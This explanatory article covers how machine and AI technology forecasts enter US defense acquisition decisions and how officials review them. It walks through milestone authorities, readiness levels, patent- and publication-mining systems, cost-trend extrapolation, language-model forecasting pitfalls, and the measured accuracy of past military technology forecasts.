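# Human oversight of AI technology forecasts in defense acquisition decisions

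## Where does a technology forecast enter a defense acquisition decision?

Defense acquisition means deciding what military equipment to develop, paying companies to build it, and bringing it into service. Large weapons take so long to develop that the officials who approve them must judge what technology will be available years later. They rely on technology forecasts, which are statements about when a technology will reach a given maturity, performance or cost, or about which technologies will become important. Engineers, program staff and expert panels have made such forecasts for decades. A machine forecast comes wholly or mainly from a statistical model or an AI system. Human oversight of a machine forecast means that an official reviews it, has the power to change or reject it, and answers for the decision.

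The United States has the most public documentation of how technology forecasts enter defense acquisition decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Department of Defense expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on developing and buying its costliest weapons, and that its major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. At that pace, a program that starts in 2026 will deliver in about 2038.

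### From a need to a funded program

Three systems have to align before a weapon program exists: one determines what the armed forces need, another provides the money, and a third manages development and purchase. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School study, draws on earlier work by Mortlock and Dew to describe how badly these systems fit together. Threats drive the statement of needs, the calendar drives the budget, and milestone reviews drive the acquisition system. The program manager, who runs a program day to day, has to satisfy all three.

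One complaint in GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) is that the Defense Department must secure long-term funding early, even before it knows what the military needs. At that point, someone has to estimate what will be possible and what it will cost.

Once a need is funded, the program manager proposes a pathway through the acquisition system. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) describes six. Most of the largest weapons follow the pathway for major capabilities, which has five phases. Analysts first compare possible solutions. Engineers then build and test the uncertain parts in the "technology maturation and risk reduction" phase. A contractor designs the complete system in the third phase, factories produce it in the fourth, and the armed forces operate and maintain it in the fifth. Milestones A, B and C are formal reviews at which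 a named official decides whether the program may enter the second, third and fourth phases, respectively. Milestone B matters most for forecasts because the department then commits to designing a whole system around technologies that may still be unfinished.

A faster pathway, the middle tier of acquisition, skips the three milestones. A program on it must either field a working prototype within five years, or start production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

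### The decision authority and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The decision authority, traditionally called the "milestone decision authority" in the United States, approves a program's move to its next phase. Under the Department of Defense instruction, this official also sets the program's decision points and approves its acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the system. The official chooses which documents the program manager must supply from those required by regulation rather than statute, and so has some say over what evidence reaches the review.

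For the most closely supervised category of large program (ACAT ID), the decision authority is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. For others it is usually the acquisition chief of the military service, who may delegate the role. Recent reforms move this authority further down. In November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that program executive officers, who had each overseen a group of programs, would become portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs). *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes him as saying that authority would run directly from the program manager to the PAE, the "single accountable official". Congress then wrote the change into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*, the act centralizes program management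 under one PAE. Aerospace America's *An AIAA Perspective on the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that PAEs may modify, terminate or accelerate programs across a portfolio.

The Air Force switched from program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs) on July 4, 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice for Air Force acquisition staff, states that PAEs now hold decision authority, including milestone decision authority, except for ACAT ID programs, certain special-interest programs, and programs under a separate manager for critical major weapon systems. For most Air Force programs, the person weighing a forecast is therefore a PAE.

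Other names have changed too, though less completely than the announcements might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) describes "Department of War" as a secondary designation, so "Department of Defense" remains correct. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the new requirements process to January 15, 2026, and a further amendment of the pathways instruction to April 8. Two more changes come from the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025), but these are plans, and some offices may not have carried them out.

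| Older name | Current name | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Department of Defense; Department of War as secondary designation | Both in use |
| Defense Acquisition System | Warfighting Acquisition System | New name in strategy and memoranda; the governing directive keeps the old one |
| Program executive officer | Portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) | In force across the Air Force since July 4, 2026 |
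| Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) | Joint Force Requirements Process | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| Configuration steering board, which weighs changes to a program's requirements | Capability trade council | Planned since November 2025 |
| Analysis of alternatives, a formal comparison of possible solutions | Experiments and demonstrations | Planned since November 2025 |
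| Milestone decision authority | Unchanged | Still the term in the Air Force's 2026 delegation |

### Baselines and estimates

The program baseline is the approved set of cost, schedule and performance figures against which the department later judges a program. Last treats the baseline and the acquisition strategy as the two documents that set a program's course for years, and both are forecasts, though neither is labeled as one. Once the milestone is approved, delivering later than the estimated date counts as the program's failure, even if the date was never realistic.

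The baseline can draw on two kinds of estimate. The program office estimate comes from the office that runs the program, which will lose its work if the program is rejected. An independent estimate comes from an outside office, which has less to gain from a low figure. The two often rely on much of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Past program baselines have often been unreliable. GAO finds that the most expensive programs have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and missed their delivery schedules since 1990. Older research by Drezner and Krop, cited by Last, found that most programs breach their baseline at some point.

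### Technology readiness levels

Most officials rate how finished a technology is on a common scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), which began at NASA and runs from 1 to 9. In a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft program, the aircraft cannot fly the required distance without a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's. A forecasting model gives a 70% chance that the battery will reach TRL 6 within three years.

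| TRL | What engineers have shown | The battery at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | A chemical reaction that could store more energy |
| 2 | Concept for an application | A paper design for a cell |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | A test cell that holds the expected charge |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | Several cells with basic control electronics on a bench |
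| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | The same parts in flight-like cold and vibration |
| 6 | Prototype working in a relevant environment | A near-complete pack under flight-like loads |
| 7 | System prototype working in an operational environment | A prototype pack flying in the aircraft |
| 8 | Final system qualified by test | The production pack through its acceptance tests |
| 9 | System proven in real missions | The pack in service |

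GAO notes that TRL 8 marks the end of true system development in almost all cases. A battery at TRL 6 therefore still needs substantial development, which the 70% forecast does not cover. The steps on the scale are also unequal, so going from 6 to 8 may take longer than going from 3 to 6. Someone also has to decide what counts as a "relevant environment". A pack that passes in a mild test chamber might fail in a harsh one, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

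### Four points at which a forecast matters

Research managers are the first to use a forecast, when they choose what to fund before any program exists. For the battery, they might have to choose among several cell chemistries. A mistake at this stage does fairly little harm if they fund more than one, but it is hard to notice because nobody finds out how the unfunded chemistries would have performed.

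The next judgment is whether a technology is mature enough to enter a program. The department's research and engineering side conducts or approves independent technical risk assessments for this purpose, and AFACPO lists February 2025 guidance for assessing readiness. These assessments measure current maturity, but letting an unfinished technology into a program also relies on a forecast that it will be ready by the time the rest of the system needs it. The department often lets such technologies in. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025, even though the pathway allows at most five years. Nine programs that entered with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. GAO recommended that such programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

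Forecasts enter at a third point when planners set the program's cost and schedule. A baseline usually needs a single date, whereas an honest forecast gives a range of dates with probabilities. That range tends to disappear when a planner enters "year three" on a chart. The loss is worse when a program depends on several new technologies. If the aircraft needed three, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all three arriving on time would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The schedule would probably fail even though each technology was likely to be on time. GAO also found programs that postponed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates, which suggests that a published date can remain in place after the forecast behind it no longer holds.

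The last point where a forecast enters the decision is the choice between buying now and waiting for something better. Analyses of alternatives have been a natural place to compare these options, but the Department of War wants to replace them with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology. It also discourages waiting by telling its buyers to accept more risk and to favor equipment that arrives sooner, even if it misses some requirements. GAO recommends a middle course, which is to field a useful first version without the immature technology and add it later. For the aircraft, that means a shorter range at first and an airframe with room for a different battery.

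### Using AI to decide, and buying AI

An AI system can enter an acquisition decision as a tool that helps officials decide what to buy, such as a model that forecasts the battery's readiness, or as something they buy, such as software that flies the aircraft. The first role is the subject here, but much of the published policy on AI and acquisition concerns the second. The DAU log, for example, lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, which covers whether a product works but not how far a program manager should trust a forecast. One issue of Defense Acquisition magazine (2025) covers both roles, with one article about language models in the acquisition work of Space Systems Command and another that proposes a scale for rating how often pilots must intervene when an AI system is flying.

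The two roles overlap when a ministry buys a forecasting tool. Software purchasing rules apply to the tool, but they do not determine how much weight its output should have at Milestone B.

Official interest in the deciding role is recent and still loosely described. The Department of War's aims include using AI to reduce administrative work and "plan our purchases". To test a similar use, Last gave eight AI models the planning scenario of the Joint Common Missile, a canceled program, and compared 240 runs with the answers of 31 acquisition professionals. The models had to choose a strategy and baseline figures, which is a broader task than forecasting one technology.

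### Words for human review

Writers on automation distinguish three arrangements by the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each machine output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, so an output takes effect unless someone stops it. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews the results afterwards.

A milestone decision appears to have a human in the loop, since nothing happens until the decision authority signs, but the steps before it may not. Suppose a model screens two hundred battery projects each month and passes ten to the research office. An analyst who only glances at the list for oddities is on the loop. The PAE who later approves one of the ten never sees the other hundred and ninety, so that approval does not put a human in the loop for the screening.

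An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change a machine forecast, such as lowering the battery's 70% forecast to 50% after a supplier goes bankrupt. Reviewers can override too rarely or too often. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence that should have prompted a different judgment. A reviewer who has read about the bankruptcy and leaves the forecast at 70% may be showing automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide, as when a reviewer rejects a well-tested model because it was wrong about one earlier battery.

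### What a decision authority can do with 70%

The decision authority has roughly four choices: commit to the new battery, wait, fund a fallback, or ask for more evidence. The forecast alone cannot determine which is best, because that also depends on how valuable success would be and how damaging failure would be.

Let *G* be the gain from committing now rather than waiting if the battery arrives on time, and *L* the loss if it does not. If the probability of on-time arrival is *p*, committing is better on average when *p* × *G* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is larger than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a 70% chance and a 60% chance both favor committing. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is about 67%, so a reviewer who lowers the forecast from 70% to 60% changes the decision from committing to waiting.

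A fallback might be a second design that uses today's battery and flies a shorter distance. Suppose it costs $20 million and would cut the loss from a late battery from $150 million to $50 million. If the battery has a 30% chance of being late, the fallback saves $30 million on average, so it is worth funding. If the model had put the chance of an on-time battery at 90%, the average saving would appear to be only $10 million, less than the fallback's cost. A forecast that was overconfident by twenty points would lead the program to reject a second design it should have funded.

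More evidence is the easiest thing to request, but requesting it can simply delay the decision. A six-month pack test is worth running only if some possible result would change the choice. If the threshold for committing is 67%, a test that could lower the estimate to 40% is useful. But if the test could only move the estimate between 68% and 75%, the authority would commit either way, just six months later.

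## How do machines forecast defense technology?

If a machine produced the 70% forecast for the battery, a reviewer needs to know how, because the main methods predict different things and fail in different ways. One method searches papers and patents for signs that a field is about to grow. Another extends a past trend in cost or performance. A newer one asks a large language model, an AI system that generates text, for a probability.

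### Finding emerging fields in papers and patents

The US intelligence agencies tested the first method from 2011 to 2017 in a research program called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), funded by their Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA based the program on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave discernible traces in public papers and patents. Researchers who work on a new kind of battery cell, for example, publish results, cite one another, hold workshops and eventually file patents. Software that processed all of this literature might detect the pattern before an analyst did.

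In *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, program manager Murdick (2010) presented the plan to prospective contractors. Analysts needed months to assess a single technical area at the time, and he wanted software that could assess every area in under 24 hours and repeat the assessment monthly. The software would extract facts from the full text of each document, combine them across related documents, look for turning points over time, score the signs of emergence, and rank the technical areas in a queue. Analysts would be able to check the evidence behind each ranking. The plan excluded user interfaces, but *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (Michaelis, McGuinness et al., 2014) later described work on turning the record of where a forecast came from into an explanation that people could read.

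BAE Systems, a defense contractor, built one of the FUSE systems, ARBITER. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes how ARBITER analyzes technical terms. The software first picks out noun phrases that occur often in one field's documents and rarely elsewhere. It then calculates more than 200 indicators for each term. Some count the inventors and organizations that use the term each year, or the patents that include it in their independent claims, a sign of legal acceptance. Others depend on wording. Phrases like "was used for" suggest that a technology is in practical use, while sentences that contrast it with older work suggest an early stage.

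ARBITER reduces each yearly series to a single number, such as its slope or average growth rate. A Bayesian network, which updates the probability of an outcome as evidence comes in, combines 30 to 50 of these numbers into a score that predicts how sharply use of the term will rise over the next three years. A score of zero means no rise.

Two measures of such a system's performance are precision, the share of flagged terms that did rise, and recall, the share of rising terms that it flagged. For US patents, ARBITER scored about one half on both. For Chinese patents, its precision was 0.61 and its recall 0.47, but the researchers suspect that precision was higher only because more of the Chinese terms were rising. A term's past momentum was the best predictor of its future use. The indicators were much better at identifying which terms would rise than at predicting how far, so a reviewer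 should put little weight on the size of a score.

A combined score can hide useful evidence. In one published example, ARBITER used data up to 2007 and gave "quantum computing" a score of zero for 2010, because patents had rarely used the term. But quantum computing ranked highest of the example's ten computing terms on another indicator, the number of inventors who described it as their invention. The final score alone would have given an analyst no reason to look further.

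A second FUSE team, led from Columbia University, worked mainly with journal articles. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, scored each term's actual growth with the formula

(1 − *r*/*f*) × (1 − 1/*f*)

where *r* is a weighted average of the yearly number of articles containing the term up to the forecast date, and *f* is the same average at the target date. A term that went from 2 articles a year to 10 would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A term that did not grow scores zero. The team tested its forecasts on 5,923 terms, using 3.8 million full articles and 48 million bibliographic records. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.43 with actual growth, where 1 would mean that it put the terms in exactly the right order and 0 that it did no better than chance. Without the text of the articles, using only details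 such as authors, citations and journals, the correlation fell to 0.34.

Those figures depend on a narrow definition of success, since the formula counted only articles in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A battery chemistry that spread through specialist journals and then into factories could have scored zero. The system also assumed that no term had a synonym, so a technology that researchers renamed would appear to decline under its old name.

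Defining success was a problem throughout FUSE. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, report that the program tried several definitions, including agreement with experts and later use of a term. After consulting potential users, it settled on a minimum useful standard of 33% precision and 50% recall. If 100 terms were going to take off, a system could meet that standard by flagging 50 of them along with 100 that would not. Such a list is good enough for an analyst choosing what to read, but it is a poor basis for refusing to fund a field, since it would miss half of the fields that will grow.

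### Predicting which research clusters will grow

Klavans and his co-authors tried to meet the FUSE standard with groups of papers instead of single terms. They used citations to divide tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, each roughly matching a research problem. They called a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its past peak to a date three years ahead.

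Their forecast was a weighted sum of four indicators, each on a standardized scale:

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| How recently the cluster reached its peak share of papers | 0.292 |
| How recent its papers are | 0.473 |
| Whether its papers have begun to cite newer work | 0.100 |
| How many of its papers appear in top journals | 0.113 |

Like ARBITER, this formula mostly detects momentum. In one test year, 18% of the larger clusters that were at their peak later grew exceptionally, compared with less than 1% of those that had peaked three years earlier. The formula is therefore likely to miss a field that revives after a long quiet period.

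When Klavans and colleagues set aside clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year, the method met the FUSE standard in six of nine broad fields of science and ten of eleven computing disciplines. With all clusters included, it fell short in every year. The test was also easier than real forecasting. For most years, the clusters reflected citations from later papers, which a forecaster at the time could not have had. Only the forecasts for 2013 and 2014 avoided this, and the researchers had fitted the formula to those two years. They also chose how many clusters to flag by looking at how many had grown, although the share was steady enough that a forecaster could have guessed it fairly well.

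A similar four-indicator model did much worse in real use. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), originally used it in a public tool called the Map of Science. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged grew as predicted. How poor that result is depends on how common such growth was. Klavans and his co-authors found it in about 1.5% of larger clusters, and if that rate applied, 10% would be more than six times better than chance. In the data ETO used to train its next model, the rate was below 9%. If it was close to 9% among the clusters the original model chose from, picking at random would have done almost as well.

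ETO has since replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 indicators. ETO reports large gains in predictive power, but reviewers cannot check the network by hand as they could the old model's formula. ETO tested the network on clusters from the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022, so the test does not show how well the network will do in later years. Forecasts made from the July 2026 data cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them before 2029.

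Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, find that the language of patents can hint at new combinations of technologies even decades in advance. That could help a research manager, but a program with a five-year deadline needs an estimate of when a technology will be ready. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues trained a neural network to judge a technology's maturity from yearly publication counts. Its accuracy averaged 84.6%, but they tested it on only six technologies. It also sorts technologies into only two classes, "emergent" and "growth", so it could not tell TRL 5 from TRL 6.

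All of these methods depend on published work, which is a serious limitation for a defense ministry. ETO's *Documentation* warns that the Map of Science leaves out classified research, trade secrets and papers that appear only in China-based journals, and that its data for the latest one to two years are incomplete. If a rival government classified a promising line of battery research, public papers on it would stop appearing and the software would record a decline, so the forecast would be most misleading when the rival had found something worth hiding.

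### Extending a trend in cost or performance

Flagging a field as growing does not predict a technology's price or delivery date. If people already make and sell the technology, a forecaster can extend its past trend. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually more slowly.

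Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turn this observation into a forecast with a stated margin of error. The input is a yearly record of what one unit costs. They take the logarithm of the cost, *y*, and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Each year the log cost changes by a steady amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so an unexpected increase in one year raises the expected cost in every later year. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster starts from today's log cost and adds *τ* times the average past yearly change.

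The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate over the *τ* years, which contributes a variance of *K*²*τ*. The drift is also only an estimate. If it comes from *m* yearly changes, its variance is *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the drift by *τ* multiplies that variance by *τ*². Adding the two parts gives the variance of the forecast error:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Suppose the log cost of the battery's cells has drifted by −0.10 a year, close to the rate for solar modules since 1980, *K* is 0.15, and the record contains 15 yearly changes. Over ten years the expected change in log cost is −1, so the median forecast is *e*⁻¹, or about 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.61. A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.61, or 1.20, on either side of −1, so the cells will probably cost between 11% and 122% of today's price.

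A program office could accurately describe this forecast in several ways. It could say that the cost is expected to fall by almost two thirds, that there is about a 69% chance the cost will at least halve, or that there is about a 5% chance the cells will be more expensive than they are now. The 37% figure is the median. Because costs can overshoot by more than they can undershoot, the average outcome is higher, at about 44%, so a budget based on the median would be too small on average.

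Even the wide range above is too narrow, because it is calculated as if *K* were known. The forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same short record, so the errors follow Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. Farmer and Lafond also find that shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. Accounting for both effects widens the range, and a shorter record widens it far more.

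| Assumptions | 95% range after ten years, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| 15 yearly changes, *K* known | 11% to 122% |
| 15 yearly changes, *K* estimated | 10% to 137% |
| 15 yearly changes, *K* known, a quarter of each shock repeated the next year | 9% to 153% |
| 5 yearly changes, *K* estimated | 4% to 360% |

A forecast based on only five yearly changes gives almost no information about cost in ten years. New military technologies often have short records, so the length of the record is one of the first things a reviewer should check.

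The next check is whether the method suits the technology. Farmer and Lafond tested it by forecasting costs from past dates and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. They started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, so the test covers technologies already known to be improving. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, computer hardware, household goods and energy sources, and none is a weapon. Faster trends are also less certain. The data suggest a typical *K* of about 0.10 for a drift of −0.10, but about 0.40 for a drift of −0.50.

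Prices can also be hard to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond note that television sets improved so much that the price of "a television" does not measure the same thing from one period to another. The problem is worse for combat aircraft, since each generation does more than the last. The method was also developed for cost, but the aircraft needs a battery with twice the energy per kilogram. A forecaster could put energy per kilogram into the same formula, but would need to test it on that kind of data first. Even if the past trend is smooth, a given chemistry can store only so much energy. A fall in the cost of cells also does not indicate when a complete pack will reach TRL 6.

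A program office might support its date-based forecast with a second method, commonly Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement should add little to a reviewer's confidence.

### Asking a language model

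A language model can attempt forecasts even when there is no yearly data to extrapolate. Someone writes a question with a deadline and a test for success, such as "Will this battery pack reach TRL 6 by October 2029?" The model can answer from its training alone, or software can first retrieve relevant documents and add passages from them to the question. The model often lists reasons before giving a probability. Since the answer can change from one run to the next, a careful forecaster asks several times and averages the probabilities.

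A language model's forecast is convenient because a decision authority can read it without knowing statistics, but it is hard to check. Anyone with the cost record can recalculate the 69% chance that the cells will halve in price, but the language model's 70% is part of the text it generated, and no formula connects it to a set of past cases. The model's stated reasons may be sensible, but they do not necessarily explain how it arrived at the number. A reviewer can check the facts in them, and should still want to know how often the model's earlier 70% forecasts came true.

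*Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* tested this method on a benchmark of 4,760 real scientific events. Models had to judge whether each advance was feasible, reason about how it would work, propose a solution and predict its timing. They could recognize plausible research directions when choosing among candidates, but could not reliably predict outcomes. A model might therefore be useful for listing promising battery chemistries and still give an unreliable probability that one of them will be ready on time. The result applies to the models tested, so a ministry that adopted a newer one would have to repeat the test.

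Tests on past events are easy to get wrong because of leakage, when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Suppose a ministry tests a model on whether a certain radar reached TRL 7 by 2023. If the training data include a 2024 article about the radar, the model may repeat the answer, and its score won't measure how well it forecasts. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2022 does not reliably prevent this. Retrieval can cause the same problem if the search returns a web page updated after the event. The safest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but then the ministry has to wait for the results.

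The wording of a question can also change the answer. The probability that the pack will reach TRL 6 by October 2029 and the probability that it will fail to do so should add up to 100%, but a model that receives the two questions separately may give 70% and 45%. A reviewer can check for this by asking the same question in several ways. The reviewer can also vary the deadline, since a later deadline should never make success less likely. If the question includes the program office's planned date, or retrieval brings in the office's own briefings, the model may largely repeat the office's view, in which case its answer is not an independent estimate.

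Using several models may not solve these problems, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and a retrieval system may give all of them the same documents. If the battery's supplier has published a series of optimistic press releases, every model might overestimate its chances. Suppose five models are each typically off by 15 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the five will typically be off by about 7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will still be off by about 14, so five similar answers are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

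### What defense organizations are known to use

Most public evidence about these tools concerns research and general access. This is much weaker than evidence that a machine forecast affected an acquisition decision, for which a source would have to identify the forecast, the decision it informed and the official who used it.

Guarguaglini's *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* describes a project by the alliance's Science and Technology Organization and its Communications and Information Agency to assess the military implications of AI. People did the scanning, beginning with a workshop of more than 80 AI experts in The Hague. Attendees saw demonstrations of AI trained on NATO data, but the article doesn't mention machine forecasts of technology or their use in deciding what to buy.

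Researchers at armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, have come closer to automating the task. Dolamic, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues developed a method that uses patents, publications and Wikipedia page views to score technologies for novelty, growth, impact and coherence. They intend it to replace some of the slow and expensive work of human experts. Although the method comes from a procurement agency, its publication does not establish that Swiss officials have bought anything because of it.

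ETO reports that people in government regularly consult its Map of Science for decisions about research planning and national security. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024), a CSET brief, also promotes this kind of data for planning. Such use is plausible at the earliest of the four points at which forecasts matter, when research managers choose which fields to fund. The reported use does not extend to milestone decisions, for which a three-year forecast of publication growth would be of little help.

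The US Department of Defense has given its staff access to commercial language models through GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that opened in December 2025. A program analyst could use it to estimate the battery's chances or just to shorten a memo, and figures on access and logins do not distinguish between these uses. The Naval Postgraduate School study is better evidence of how language models handle an acquisition problem, but it was only an experiment.

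Companies also sell portfolio analytics software, which combines data on budgets, contracts and suppliers across many programs. Some of these products may help spot late deliveries or fragile supply chains, but a vendor's claim that its software predicts delays needs to be backed by a record of past predictions. A contract shows that a ministry bought the software, but neither the contract nor the vendor's claim shows whether a decision authority relied on the output.

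Informal use is even harder to document. An analyst might ask a chatbot when the battery will be ready, find the answer reasonable and type "2029" into a briefing chart. When the chart reached the portfolio acquisition executive, nothing on it would show that the date came from a chatbot.

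## How accurate are technology forecasts, and how soon does anyone find out?

If technology forecasts were usually right, a date on a briefing chart would do little harm even if no one could trace its source. The most relevant test for defense covers forecasts that people made in the 1990s, without AI. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions of military technology for about 2020 and asked ten Army scientists how many had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, surprisingly high for predictions made two or three decades ahead.

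### Forecasts from the 1990s of warfare in 2020

The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study project, and a novel. Kott and Perconti considered only ground warfare and excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each assessor had 20 to 30 years of experience and judged only the statements in fields they knew. Between four and ten people judged each statement, for a total of 637 assessments.

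A forecast counted as entirely true if a system of that kind had reached TRL 8, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. Assessors could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing judgment instead of averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

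| Category | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |

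The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts from 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but those about computers and communication did much better than the rest. The battery for the uncrewed aircraft is a physical technology, so 0.65 is a fairer guide to it than 0.76. Kott and Perconti put their own statements about batteries and hybrid power in the platforms category.

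### What the 0.76 leaves out

The timing of the assessment probably lowered the score a little. The study came out two years before 2020, and some of the Army project's predictions were for 2025, so a technology that looked unfinished could still have arrived on time. Partial credit made little difference. Only ten of the 81 forecasts received a fractional score, and between 56 and 59 were entirely true, so counting only those would still give about 70%.

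The selection of statements matters more. Kott and Perconti dropped predictions that were too vague to judge, such as a "growing role of information", and those that nobody could check from open sources. They had little choice, but a planner reading the same books in 1999 would have seen the vague predictions too. Some of the remaining predictions were easy, such as O'Hanlon's that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than those of the 1990s. Judging how much skill a score of 0.76 represents requires a baseline, such as the score of educated people guessing at the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasting exercises that his philanthropic foundation could learn from, and found that this study and several others lacked a convincing baseline.

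Some of the 81 predictions also contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. The sources disagreed similarly about lasers. These four predictions are among only nine about weapons fired at visible targets, and at most two of the four could be entirely true, which may partly explain that category's low score. A planner in the 1990s would have had to choose between the sources, and their average accuracy doesn't show how well that planner would have chosen.

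Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some other field, they reworded this to say that it would be available by then. This put sources such as O'Hanlon, who supplied 33 of the statements and had discussed his uncertainties at length, at a disadvantage. The rewording also makes it impossible to check whether the forecasters' confidence matched their accuracy. A success rate of about 76% would be poor if they felt 95% sure on average, but would mean they were too cautious if they felt 60% sure.

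The study did not count the technologies that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps its most profound limitation, because missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. A ministry that acted on every correct forecast could still have met an enemy weapon that none of the five sources mentioned. The assessors were Army employees. Kott was the chief scientist and Perconti the director of the Army Research Laboratory, which uses long-range forecasts to justify its work. There is no sign that these ties biased the scores, but a repeat with outside assessors would be more convincing.

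### Why another study found 14%

Kott and Perconti compare their result with a much worse one from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). In that study, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. People made these forecasts too, though some used quantitative methods.

Much of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, gives the example of a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, which would succeed only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

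Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that the battery pack will reach TRL 8 in 2046. The 30% rule counts the forecast as correct if the pack reaches TRL 8 within six years of that date, from 2040 to 2052. If the pack gets there in 2036, the forecast fails because the pack came too early, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as entirely true. If the pack gets there in 2050, the forecast succeeds under the 30% rule but fails under theirs.

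Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. An event that happened at all therefore had about an even chance of happening by the predicted date. Counting every event that met its deadline as a success would have given a success rate of roughly 50% for those events, even if few of them fell inside the window. The rate for all forecasts would be lower because some events never happened. The remaining gap to 0.76 could come from Kott and Perconti's acceptance of experimental systems from any country, their choice of statements, or differences between the technologies.

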